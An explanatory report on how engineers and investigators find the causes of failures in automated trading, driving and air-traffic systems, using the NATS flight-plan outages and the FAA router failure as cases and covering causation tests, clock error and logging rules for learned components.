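# Finding the cause of failures in automated trading, traffic and air-traffic systems

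## What is automated, what is learned, and what counts as a cause

Failure investigation means finding out why a technical system stopped working properly, so that its operators can restore it and prevent another failure. Engineers developed its methods on machines whose parts followed written designs. Software that trades securities, drives vehicles or handles flight data is harder to investigate because it can go wrong faster than anyone can watch, and some of its parts now follow patterns that nobody wrote down.

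Two failures in late 2026 drew wide attention to the subject. On 8 September a software defect corrupted flight data at NATS, the UK's air traffic control company. Airlines delayed, cancelled or diverted more than 2,000 flights, according to NATS's preliminary investigation report (2026). On 13 November a flood of messages overwhelmed a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network, and the agency stopped flights nationwide for four and a half hours, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026). Neither NATS nor the FAA's contractor named machine learning as the cause.

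A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules. This difference affects how investigators work, because much of what they know comes from hand-written software. Learned components range from a simple regression with three fitted numbers, which an investigator can check with a calculator, to a vision model with millions of fitted numbers, which is too large to check that way.

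### Three kinds of system

Trading here means buying and selling securities on exchanges. Market-making software posts offers to buy and to sell the same security and aims to earn the difference between the two prices. Order-sending software breaks a large order into small ones so that its size does not move the price against the trader. One common type tries to match the volume-weighted average price, the day's average price with each trade weighted by its size. If a fund wants 100,000 shares and the program forecasts that a fifth of the day's trading will happen in the first hour, the program sends orders for 20,000 shares in that hour. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the industry standards body FMSB, describes one design in which learned models forecast prices and volumes, while ordinary rules split, schedule and send the orders. If a forecast is wrong, the program will follow a bad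 plan even when its rules work correctly.

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a road vehicle without a human driver. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical design. Cameras and other sensors feed perception components, eight in the example, which find and identify objects. Other components merge those results and work out where the vehicle is. A planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Some operators add remote assistance, in which people at a distance respond to requests from the vehicle or advise it. Rail and road signals are similar systems because a machine also controls who may move. A railway interlocking, for example, holds a signal at red while another train occupies the route.

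Flight-data systems handle the written information used in air traffic control. The core system at NATS, which the company calls the National Airspace System, stores flight plans, processes changes to them, allocates the identification codes that aircraft transmit, and matches each plan to a radar track. When controllers lost some of the live flight data on 8 September, they could still see aircraft on radar and speak to them, but they had to hand aircraft over to neighbouring centres manually. That takes more work per aircraft, so NATS let fewer aircraft in. Flow-management systems deal with the same limit in advance by forecasting where traffic will exceed what controllers can handle.

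### Where learned components are in service

| System | Learned | Hand-written rules or human decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities trading | Forecasts of price, volume and liquidity; in some systems, the choice of exchange and the splitting of orders | The surrounding trading program; price limits, caps on order size, position limits | FMSB |
| Automated vehicles: perception | Detection and recognition of objects | None in the typical design | National Academies |
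| Automated vehicles: merging of sensor data, planning, control | Possible in each | Possible in each | National Academies |
| UK flight data | None mentioned | Flight plans, amendments, identification codes, matching to radar | NATS |
| US flow management | Congestion forecasts and suggested routes | Specialists and controllers decide | Davis |

The evidence behind the rows varies in strength. FMSB drew on discussions with its own member firms, which have an interest in showing that existing controls suffice. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, also found firms increasingly using AI to support decisions in algorithmic trading, based on surveys and roundtables held in 2024 for its *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025). FMSB understood in February 2026 that no firm was using generative AI, the kind that produces text or other new content, directly in trading.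 IOSCO's guidance for supervisors, issued three months later, nevertheless covers generative and agentic systems, according to the summary in Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026).

The vehicle rows describe a typical architecture and not any company's fleet, so an investigator has to establish afresh which parts of a given vehicle are learned. The last row concerns the FAA's SMART tool, which uses machine learning to advise people and controls no aircraft, according to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

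In trading and air traffic, learned components mostly supply a forecast or a recommendation, and a rule or a person determines what action follows. An investigator can examine the output that was passed to that rule or person. Automated vehicles have less separation between output and action, because a perception model's output feeds directly into the choice of path within a fraction of a second, and the planner may itself be learned.

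### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when it is hard to explain from the outside. Secrecy, complexity and learning can each make a system opaque, and an investigator lacks something different in each case.

Secrecy can keep outside engineers from getting the information they need to test an explanation. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the FAA's telecommunications, blamed the November failure on an incompatibility between two types of network router. WPXI noted that the company did not name the manufacturer or say what it had changed to prevent a repeat. CNN reported that the new routers came from Juniper Networks, but an outside engineer would also need the software versions and settings to connect the same equipment and see whether the flood returns. A contract or a regulator's order can require the company to disclose these details.

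In a complex system, even an investigator who has every file can be unable to narrow down the possible causes of a failure. A network of 100 devices contains 4,950 different pairs, even before counting the different orders in which messages can arrive. Hindustan Times' *FAA contractor blames routers' ‘incompatibility’ for nationwide ground stop* quotes a statement by the contractor, L3Harris, that the incompatibility had escaped "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification". L3Harris was describing its own diligence, but 68 devices of the same model as the failed router were already running, so it is plausible that tests of single devices would have found nothing.

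How complex a system looks also depends on the observer's technical knowledge. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed ten firms that trade by algorithm and found that some compliance departments lacked strong technical knowledge of algorithmic trading, which limited their ability to challenge the traders (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA multi firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). Such a department may be unable to question the code even if it has full access to it.

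Hand-written software normally has a specification, a document stating what each part should do, so an investigator can identify a fault as a departure from it. A learned component has a set of training examples instead, as the National Academies point out, and the set is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. Their report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. An engineer could have read that whole program without finding a wrong line, because the defect lay in what the examples had allowed the model to learn.

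FMSB expects practical limits on how far complex models can be explained, and recommends that firms monitor outputs and put independent controls around the model. This is sensible advice for a firm that wants to cap its losses, but it only partly helps an investigator, because a record of outputs can show when a model went wrong without showing why. A component can be secret, complex and learned at once. It is still worth working out which of these is blocking the inquiry, because a court order that opens a company's files does not make a vision model understandable.

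### Fault, trigger, failure and cause

People use "cause" to mean several different things after a failure, and an invented example helps to separate them. A city computer controls the traffic lights at a junction. Its program times a 30-second green light by subtracting the time the light turned green from the time on the local clock. One autumn night the light turns green at 1:59:50. Ten seconds later the clocks go back from 2:00 to 1:00, and the program calculates that the light has been green for minus 59 minutes and 50 seconds. It keeps the light green for an hour too long, and the cross street stays red.

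- The **fault** is the defect that can lead to a failure, whether in code, data, configuration, hardware or a model. Here it is the use of local clock time in the subtraction. It had sat in the program harmlessly since the last clock change.
- The **trigger** is the input or event that turns an existing fault into a failure: the clocks going back.
- The **failure** is the moment at which the system stops delivering the service it should. It comes when the 30 seconds are up and the light does not change.
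- A **contributing factor** makes the failure likelier or worse without being enough to produce it. The alarm for a stuck light went to a mailbox that nobody reads at night, so no engineer stepped in.
- The **probable cause** is the formal finding of an accident-investigation board on why an accident happened. Suppose a driver on the cross street gives up waiting, crosses on red and hits another car. The board might name the driver's decision, the stuck signal or both.

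The city also had a standby controller, which ran the same program and made the same subtraction. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which the main system and its backup fail for the same reason.

NATS attributed the corrupted data in the UK failure to an old, previously unknown software defect and a coincidence of very specific events. Eastern Eye's *How did a software glitch lasting milliseconds ground thousands of flights?* describes the sequence. At around 10 a.m. the system was processing a manual request for an aircraft code when a higher-priority message arrived, so it paused the request. The defect then kept the request from restarting correctly, and the resulting corruption passed into later updates of flight data. The fault is the defect in the code that resumes a paused request, and the trigger is the interruption at that instant. The connection between the London centre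 and the core system then dropped, as a safeguard was designed to make it do. An investigator who stopped at the broken connection would have mistaken that safeguard for the fault.

The US case is harder to classify. L3Harris said the router incompatibility was "compounded" by a recent change of one circuit from copper to fibre. That could mean the flood would not have started without the new circuit, which would make the change the trigger, or that the new circuit enlarged a flood that would have happened anyway, which would make the change a contributing factor. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told Congress that L3Harris had been too slow to identify and isolate the problem, the Hindustan Times reported. His criticism concerns how long the failure lasted, and it could be true whatever started the flood.

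### The but-for test and its limit

Investigators usually use the but-for test to tell a cause from a circumstance that merely happened to be present. A factor passes if the failure would not have happened without it. The faulty subtraction and the clock change both pass, because the light would have changed after 30 seconds if either had been absent. The unread mailbox does not pass, because the light would have stuck even with an engineer watching. As an explanation of why the light stayed stuck for an hour, though, the mailbox does pass, since an engineer could have reset the controller within minutes. The test gives no clear answer until the investigator has specified which outcome to explain.

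The test also admits too many factors. The electricity supply at the junction passes, for example, because without it the light would not have been stuck. Investigators therefore use their own judgement to choose, from the factors that pass, those that somebody could reasonably have changed.

A worse difficulty arises when two faults are present and either alone would have caused the failure, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose that on the same night a worn relay, the switch that feeds current to the green lamp, jammed shut as the light came on. Repairing only one of the two faults, the program or the relay, would leave the other holding the lamp on. Neither therefore counts as a cause under the test, although both plainly were.

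Engineers can solve this problem by removing factors in combination as well as one at a time. If they remove both faults, the light changes, so at least one of them mattered. Legal theorists have a more exact version, the NESS test, which counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was together sufficient. The jammed relay was sufficient by itself, and the faulty subtraction and the clock change were sufficient only together. Under this test, all three count as causes. Testing combinations takes more work, since ten suspected factors give 1,023 possible removals instead of ten. In practice, engineers test only the combinations they have some reason to suspect.

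If the inputs were recorded, an investigator can replay the failure by running them through the same software again to see whether the same output results. If it does, the investigator can change one factor, or two together, and run it again. This works well for hand-written code, because someone can correct a single line and leave the rest alone. Retraining a learned component without the suspect examples, however, produces a different model that may also behave differently on many other inputs, so a changed result is weaker evidence that those examples caused the failure.

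### Who investigates

The engineers on duty investigate first, usually while the service is still down. At NATS, a team mainly of engineers called Bronze Command works on the technical problem while operational staff in Silver Command keep the traffic safe. The operator then holds its own inquiry. NATS dated its preliminary report 16 September and promised a full one within 60 days. The supplier often knows the code best but may have the most to lose from a finding against it. NATS's supplier had delivered a permanent fix before the preliminary report came out. A regulator is more independent. The UK transport secretary ordered a review by the Civil Aviation Authority, which has six months to complete it, according to Airways Magazine's *UK Regulator to Review NATS Outage as Minister Says Resilience Falls Short*. But the Authority also licenses NATS, so harsh criticism of the company could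 reflect badly on its own supervision. An independent accident board, such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, neither runs nor licenses the systems it examines.

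## The first hours: containing the failure and keeping the evidence

The engineers on duty have to restore the service, and they also control most of the evidence about why it stopped. Some of the quickest repairs alter that evidence, so the engineers may have to decide, before anyone knows the cause, whether to restore the service quickly or preserve the evidence.

Restarting is usually the first thing to try. It takes minutes and clears problems that build up while a program runs, such as full memory or a process waiting for a reply that will never come. If the cause lies in the code or the input, the program will probably fail again. Restarting also wipes the working memory, which may hold the only record of what the program was doing when it stopped. Leaving the machine as it stopped keeps that record but prolongs the outage. Where there are two machines, engineers can restart one and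 leave the other untouched.

Switching to a backup works well when the main machine has broken. But if both machines run the same software, a common-mode failure can stop both. Many systems switch automatically, so the engineers don't decide whether to switch.

The supplier's engineers know the code best, but someone has to brief them, which takes time away from the repair. A company that calls its supplier about every alarm may also end up with staff who cannot fix much themselves. Calling early makes the most sense when the failure matches nothing in the manuals, or when it may lie between two systems maintained by different teams.

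Before changing anything, engineers should copy whatever will disappear soonest. A restart erases working memory. Queued messages can move as soon as a connection reopens, and some logs overwrite their oldest entries. Software versions and settings last longer, but an emergency repair can change them too. If a component uses a trained model, engineers should also copy the model, because a firm that retrains overnight may no longer have the old one in the morning. The service is down while engineers make these copies, so it helps to have a script ready that makes them in one step.

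NATS faced most of these choices on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, when it lost automatic processing of flight plans for six hours. (The company says its failure of September 2026 was unrelated.) The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed an independent panel, whose report was the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). According to the report, the 2023 failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

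### The flight plan that stopped the software

An airline's flight plan describes the route as a list of waypoints, which are positions with a short code, and airways, which are published routes between them. The French airline French Bee filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, accepted it and added a second, fuller list of waypoints. Both lists reached NATS at 08:32. A subsystem called FPRSA-R, which this report calls the converter, then had to cut out the UK section of the filed route and translate it for the National Airspace System.

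The converter used the fuller list to work out where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace, then searched the filed route for the codes for those two points. It found the entry point but not the exit point, because French Bee had named the airway that ran through the exit point without listing every waypoint on it. The rules allow this, so the software was designed to search for the next waypoint after the exit instead.

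| Code | Position | Result of the search in the filed route |
|---|---|---|
| APSOV | Entry to UK airspace | Found |
| SITET | Exit from UK airspace | Absent |
| ETRAT | Next waypoint after the exit | Absent |
| DVL | Deauville, France | Found, but the match was Devil's Lake, North Dakota |

Deauville and Devil's Lake share a code although they are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. The filed route contained only Devil's Lake, in the United States, which the aircraft would pass nearly six hours before it reached the UK. This left the software with a UK section whose end point came before its start point. The software raised a critical exception, an error it had no other way to handle, and shut down so that no wrong data could reach a controller.

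Six things had to coincide for this to happen, according to the investigation report by NATS:

1. The route contained two waypoints with the same code.
2. Both lay outside UK airspace, one on each side of it.
3. One of them was close enough to the UK exit point for the fallback search to reach it.
4. The filed route included the first of the two.
5. The filed route left out the second.
6. The filed route also left out the exit point itself.

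Each of the six passes the but-for test. For example, if Deauville had had a unique code, the search would have moved on to the next waypoint, LGL, which was in the filed route.

The converter had processed about 15 million plans since 2018 without this failure, which Cyprus Mail's *UK air traffic control outage caused by ‘software defect’* (2026) described as a "one in 15 million" event. That figure is a poor guide to when the failure would have recurred, because the same flight operates repeatedly on slightly different tracks, and a route that had passed through both places once could have done so again within days. NATS filtered out such plans until it installed a software fix three weeks later.

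The plan triggered the failure, but the fault was that the code lacked a rule to keep the search from going back past the entry point. The rule was in the design guide NATS had given the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, which left the rule out of the code by mistake.

This explanation was incomplete. In June 2024 a NATS engineer rebuilt the 2018 system in a simulator and gave it the same plan. The rebuilt system passed the plan to staff for manual handling and kept processing the others. It also lacked the rule, but it had a separate check that flagged an exit before an entry as invalid. The supplier left that check out when it rewrote the code in 2021. NATS could run this test only because the old software still existed, which is a good reason to keep earlier versions along with the one that failed.

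### Why the backup stopped too

When the main converter stopped, the backup took over automatically, received the same plan and stopped for the same reason. This common-mode failure took less than 20 seconds. The backup's separate power supply, data feed and equipment room protected it against a power cut or a broken cable, but not against a fault in the code, because it ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

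One remedy is to write the backup's software separately. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but told the CAA panel that cost was the main obstacle to doing it more widely. It would be cheaper to stop the backup from receiving whatever input the main system was processing when it failed. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the system should have been designed this way. Engineers who switch to a backup by hand can get the same protection by first setting aside the last input.

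Each machine wrote a log entry as it stopped, which gave the time and showed that there was a problem but did not identify the flight plan. More detailed logs were available, but the incident team did not request them until 12:26, almost four hours later. Until then, the best clue was the timing. Two machines with separate power and data feeds are unlikely to break within 20 seconds of each other, so the cause was more likely something they shared.

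### The search, from 08:32 to 14:32

NATS has four levels of engineering support, and its staff worked through them in order.

| Level | Who | First involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers on site day and night, each trained on 50 to 60 systems | 08:32 |
| 2 | Specialists in about five systems each, on call from home on public holidays | 09:06 |
| 3 | Design experts, not on call but expected to help in a major incident | 11:53 |
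| 4 | The supplier | 12:39 |

The Level 1 engineers ran checks and restarted the converter's software at 08:59, without success. They then rang the Level 2 engineer, who guided them over a video link. By 10:12 they had run out of things to try remotely. The next step was a full restart of the system, including switching the hardware off and on, which Level 1 engineers are not allowed to do alone. The Level 2 engineer drove in through heavy traffic and arrived at 11:47. At 10:58 the incident team had discussed calling Level 3, but nobody did so until 11:53. Several full restarts failed over the next 35 minutes.

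The restarts kept failing because the message switch kept resending the same flight plan to the converter. The switch holds each message in a pending queue until the converter acknowledges it. The converter had stopped before acknowledging the French Bee plan, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue and the switch sent it again whenever the connection reopened. Staff had followed procedure and created a pause queue to hold messages back during the repair, but it held only new arrivals, and the French Bee plan was already in the pending queue.

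The engineers believed that the switch was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan and looked for more complex faults inside the converter. NATS considers this misunderstanding a key factor in the length of the outage. Counting the messages in every queue, not only the one staff had just created, would have revealed the mistake.

The Level 3 engineer found an unfamiliar error message in the detailed logs and at 12:39 called Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both the converter and the switch. The supplier's engineers saw from the logs that one message was arriving repeatedly, and on a second call at 12:51 they found the pending messages. At 12:58 they told the switch's operator to move those messages into a separate queue, which isolated the French Bee plan and let the others through. Nobody yet knew why the plan had stopped the software, but they only needed to know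 where it was to restore the service. Moving the plan instead of deleting it also kept the most important piece of evidence for later study.

A password problem then caused part of a further 26-minute delay. Only one of the converter's two servers held the password database, and the engineers had started the other one first. That server rejected the correct password because it had no database to check it against. Test plans went through at 13:26, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27 after further checks. NATS counts the system as fully restored from 14:32.

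Flights continued throughout, partly because the National Airspace System always holds flight plans for the next four hours. Some staff thought this gave them nearly four hours before they would have to restrict traffic, but in practice they had about two. Stored plans go out of date as airlines change them, and staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 automatically. Restrictions also have to start early because many aircraft take off hours before they reach the UK. An hour and 40 minutes had already passed when the Level 2 engineer agreed to drive in. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, to 60 from 12:30 and to 30 from 13:00. It sees little benefit in storing more plans, because most of the extra ones would be outdated.

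NATS accepts that calling the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, earlier would most likely have shortened the outage. Automatic processing resumed an hour and 48 minutes after the call. If the call had been made at 09:06, when Level 1 rang Level 2, processing would have resumed at 10:54 at the same pace, just before the first restrictions took effect. This is a best case, because Frequentis Comsoft told the CAA panel that the engineers' earlier work had helped it to eliminate several possible causes quickly. NATS calculated the effect of removing only the Level 2 engineer's journey, which would have brought the solution forward to 11:23, and concluded that it would probably still have needed the restrictions.

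### Where NATS and the panel disagree

NATS and the CAA panel agree on the sequence of events, but not on whether the converter should have stopped. NATS argued that stopping was the safest option because the software could not tell whether one plan was affected or many. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must not lose messages, since later ones may amend earlier ones. The panel still thought that the converter should have been designed to set the plan aside and continue. The simulator test of June 2024 supports the panel on this plan, because the 2018 software did that. The test does not show what software should do about an error that no programmer foresaw. The CAA has said it will work with NATS to make sure that the converter can keep running after such an error too.

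A second disagreement concerns documentation. NATS has about 270 systems and no up-to-date map of how they connect. It rated this a minor finding, and the panel called it a major one. NATS defines a factor as major if its absence would have made the incident less likely, and a better map would not have prevented the failure. But NATS rated the late call to the supplier as major, even though it affected only how long the outage lasted. The missing map deserves the same rating, because engineers who could see how the switch fed the converter might have checked the pending queue hours earlier.

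NATS found that it had enough qualified people on duty or on call. It plans engineers' shifts around maintenance work rather than air traffic, which is why the Level 2 specialist was at home on a busy holiday. NATS estimated that keeping such specialists on site at all times would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel accepted that this might be too much, but saw a case for it in the busy summer period. A specialist on site could have tried the full restart at 10:12 instead of noon, but it would still have failed. The main benefit would have been an earlier call to Level 3 and the supplier.

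The panel was more critical of how NATS kept airlines and airports informed. NATS held its first conference call with them at 11:47, more than three hours after the failure began, and worried that earlier warnings might cause more disruption than they prevented. The panel recommended earlier notice and regular updates. According to its timeline, which draws partly on reports from airports and airlines, NATS confirmed to Gatwick at 11:40 that it had identified the fault, an hour before anyone called the supplier. An investigator should therefore treat status messages sent during a failure as evidence of what people believed at the time, and check them against the logs. NATS now recommends that response teams enter their working theories in a shared record as they go, which would make such errors easier to trace.

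### When to stop restarting

One restart is often worth the risk, but a second needs some reason to expect a different result. The following signs suggest that restarting is only repeating the failure:

- The program runs until its connection to another system reopens, and then stops. Engineers can test this by starting it with the connection closed. If it stays up, the cause is probably in what it receives.
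- The main system and the backup stop one after the other.
- The same message stays at the front of a queue, or appears in the log after every attempt.
- Each attempt is more drastic than the last, from restarting the software to cutting the power, but tells the engineers nothing new.

Other signs suggest that evidence is disappearing. The oldest entry in the log may be later than the failure, which means newer entries have overwritten those from the failure itself. A queue may be shorter after a restart, and nobody can say where the messages went. Engineers may have changed a setting without noting its old value. In any of these cases, they should stop and copy what is left before trying again.

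The French Bee flight plan remained through the 2023 restarts because it was in the message switch, which the engineers were not restarting. If someone had emptied the pending queue that morning, the converter would probably have worked again at once. But NATS would also have lost other airlines' messages, and would have had to search Eurocontrol's copies for the one that caused the failure.

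## The records an investigator needs

Record-keeping rules make an investigation depend less on luck than NATS's search for the French Bee flight plan did. But regulators wrote these rules mainly to establish what people and firms did, so the records often leave out what an engineer needs to explain a program's behaviour.

### What each sector has to keep

Securities trading has the most complete records. US exchanges and brokers report every step of an order in shares or listed options to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The steps include a broker receiving the order, sending it to another firm or exchange, and changing, cancelling or executing it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required the database after the market crash of May 2010, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*.

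The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that each firm gives the order its own identifier, and the CAT's operator links these identifiers into a chain. An investigator can therefore follow an order through several firms even if one of them split it up. An older US system, the electronic blue sheets, covers only completed trades, so it would have no record of 10,000 orders that a faulty program sent and then cancelled.

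The CAT is too slow for the first hours of a failure. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade, regulators receive unprocessed data a day later, and the corrected and linked version is due six days after the trade. It is also meant for regulators, so engineers at a trading firm have to work from their own logs. It does not show why a program placed an order. EU exchanges must record a code for the person or algorithm behind each order, which narrows the search to one program but does not preserve the program itself.

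On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the CAT. Firms would report substantially the same data, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, so the change matters more for cost and governance than for investigators.

In air traffic control, the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require recordings of radio conversations, the surveillance data that controllers use, electronic data on each flight's progress, and the background sound at controllers' desks. An investigator can use these to reconstruct what controllers heard, saw and said. The rules do not list the internal logs and message queues of flight-data software, which contained the evidence of what caused the 2023 failure.

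Cars carry event data recorders, which store a few seconds of speed, throttle and brake data around a crash. The EU has required them in all new cars since July 2024. The United States doesn't require them but sets the minimum data they must record if a car has one. For speed, the US minimum has been two samples a second over the five seconds before a crash, and a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres between samples. A US rule of December 2024 raises this to ten samples a second over 20 seconds for future vehicles.

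Such a recorder cannot show whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention, requires an additional data storage system for automated driving. It logs each time the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The manufacturer must also make it possible to identify the software version running at each event. But the log need not contain camera footage or the perception components' output.

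California goes further and requires a self-driving car to save its sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The rule applies only when there is a collision, so a robotaxi that drove past a stopped school bus and hit nobody would trigger neither this rule nor the event data recorder.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general logging duty for learned components. It requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and users can spot risks and monitor performance. It lists required entries only for remote biometric identification, so providers of other systems largely decide what to log.

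This duty was due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment delayed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. The December 2027 date applies to safety components in road-traffic management. Trading algorithms are not on the high-risk list. Cars and civil aviation come mainly under their own laws, although the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. So in 2026 the Act does not yet require operators in any of these sectors to keep a log.

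| Record | How long it lasts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | Three years; six months for options market makers' quotes | The reason for an order |
| EU exchanges' order data | Five years | The algorithm's code and fitted numbers |
| Air-traffic radio, surveillance and flight-progress data | 30 days, or longer for an investigation | Software logs and queues |
| Sound at controllers' desks | 24 hours | Software logs and queues |
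| Event data recorder | Until a later event overwrites it; locked after an airbag deploys | Who or what was driving |
| UN Regulation 157 storage system | Until the memory is full, then the oldest entries go first | Sensor data and perception outputs |
| California sensor data | Three years after the collision | Failures without a collision |
| EU AI Act logs, once the duty applies | Six months | Whatever the provider chose not to log |

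Air-traffic recordings may be kept for only thirty days, and NATS allowed itself sixty days for its full report on the failure of September 2026. Someone therefore has to order that the recordings be preserved soon after a failure, even if nobody yet knows whether they will matter.

### Which event came first

Investigators often need to know the order of two events that different machines recorded, and clock errors can make that order uncertain. Suppose one broker's program sells a large block of shares at 10:00:00.000 by its own clock, and another broker's program cancels its offers to buy at 10:00:00.080 by its own clock. If each clock may be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), the sale could have happened as late as 10:00:00.050 and the cancellation as early as 10:00:00.030. The cancellation may have come first, even though the recorded times make it look like a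 reaction to the sale.

If each clock may be wrong by up to *e* in either direction, the order of two events recorded by different clocks is certain only when their timestamps differ by more than 2*e*, because one clock may be slow by *e* and the other fast by *e*. If the clocks have different tolerances, the timestamps must differ by more than the sum of the two tolerances.

US brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time and exchanges within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), according to the CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?* The current EU rules, which have applied since 2 March 2026, set the tolerance by the speed of trading (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014*, 2025). The annexed tables (European Commission, 2025) allow high-frequency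 traders and the fastest exchanges 100 microseconds, and exchanges that take more than a millisecond to process a message one millisecond.

| Two records | Tolerance of each clock | Order certain if stamps differ by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Two US brokers | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| US broker and US exchange | 50 milliseconds; 100 microseconds | 50.1 milliseconds |
| Two US exchanges | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds |
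| Two EU high-frequency traders | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds |
| EU high-frequency trader and slower EU exchange | 100 microseconds; 1 millisecond | 1.1 milliseconds |
| Two manual orders in the US, or two voice trades in the EU | 1 second | 2 seconds |

The difference matters because a busy exchange can receive several thousand orders a second. At 5,000 a second, 500 orders arrive within 100 milliseconds but only one within 200 microseconds. After the SEC approved the CAT plan in 2016, WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* reported that people involved in the plan doubted that brokers' and exchanges' clocks would agree closely enough to give accurate data. These order counts support that doubt for two brokers reacting to the same price change.

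EU high-frequency traders must record times to a tenth of a microsecond, a thousand times finer than the error their clocks may have. The extra decimal places don't help an investigator compare times from different clocks, but they are useful for events stamped by the same clock, because those stamps contain nearly the same error.

A clock can also exceed its tolerance during the day. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, says the US limit of 50 milliseconds has to cover the time source's error, the delay in receiving its signal, and the drift of the firm's clock. If the first two take up 5 milliseconds, 45 remain for drift. A clock that runs fast by ten parts in a million gains 36 milliseconds an hour and uses up that allowance in 75 minutes. Firms must therefore check their clocks during the day as well as before the market opens, and the CAT NMS Plan requires them to log the result each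 time they synchronise. An investigator should ask for that log. If it shows that a clock was 30 milliseconds fast at 10:00, they can subtract the error and work with a much smaller *e*.

An investigator can put some events in order without relying on clocks. A message cannot arrive before it is sent, so each matched sending and receipt fixes the order of two events on different machines. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport built a method on this in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). Investigators can apply the same reasoning to the linked orders in the CAT. It cannot establish the order of events at two brokers who never exchanged a message, even indirectly, as in the example of the sale and the cancellation.

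Time stamps in vehicle records are much coarser. Under UN Regulation 157 a stamp may be wrong by up to one second, so the order of events in two cars is certain only if their stamps differ by more than two seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres in two seconds. The order is less uncertain within one car's log, because the regulation requires the log to show which came first when entries have the same stamp.

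### What a learned component adds

None of these rules requires everything that an investigator would need to run a model's decision again. An invented case shows what that involves. A car's camera model gives each object a score for how likely it is to be a pedestrian, and the car brakes if the score reaches 0.50. One evening the model gives a person 0.48, and the car does not brake. The investigator needs six kinds of record:

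- The exact version of the model, including its weights, which are the numbers fitted in training. The current version might give the same person 0.70. Without the old weights, nobody could tell whether retraining had cured a fault in the model or whether the fault was somewhere else.
- The input as the model received it. Companies often compress video before storing it, which slightly changes the picture. The model might score the compressed copy at 0.51, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it had worked.
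- The preprocessing, meaning the code and settings that crop, resize or rescale the input. If this step cut off the edge of the frame where the person stood, the stored video would show someone who was missing from the model's input. An investigator without the settings would blame the model.
- The intermediate outputs, which each component passes to the next. The camera model might have given 0.90, and a later component that averages several frames might have lowered it to 0.48. With only the final number, the investigator cannot tell which component to examine.
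- The random seeds, which are the starting values for any random numbers the model uses. Without them, a rerun might give 0.46 one time and 0.53 the next, and the investigator would learn only how widely the scores vary. Even with the seeds, some processors add numbers in a varying order, so the last digits may differ.
- The state of any model that keeps learning in service. If the camera model adjusted its weights during each trip, a copy taken the next morning would not be the model that made the decision. Engineers can rebuild the earlier state from an older copy and every update since, provided that they saved the updates in order.

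Some of these records are harder to replace than others. An engineer who has the input, weights, code and seeds can usually recompute the intermediate outputs, but nobody can recover a lost input from a score of 0.48. Some intermediate outputs are still worth saving, so that the engineer can check whether a rerun matches the original run.

If a model only advises people, as the FAA's SMART tool does, the operator should also record what appeared on the screen and what the person then did. Otherwise an investigator may find a bad recommendation and not know whether anyone followed it.

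### Flight recorders for robots and AI

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry a standard recorder, equivalent to an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and relevant parts of the machine's internal state. They argued that investigators could not otherwise discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without such openness.

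Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the idea into a draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Social robots interact with people, for example in care homes. The recorder can be a separate device or software, and it stores sensor data, movements and control decisions. A common format would let an investigator read the records of an unfamiliar robot without first learning its maker's private system.

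*A Distributed "Black Box" Audit Trail Design Specification for Connected and Automated Vehicle Data and Software Assurance* (Falco and Siegel, 2020) proposes spreading the history of a vehicle's software and data across many computers so that no single party can quietly alter it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers, keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools.

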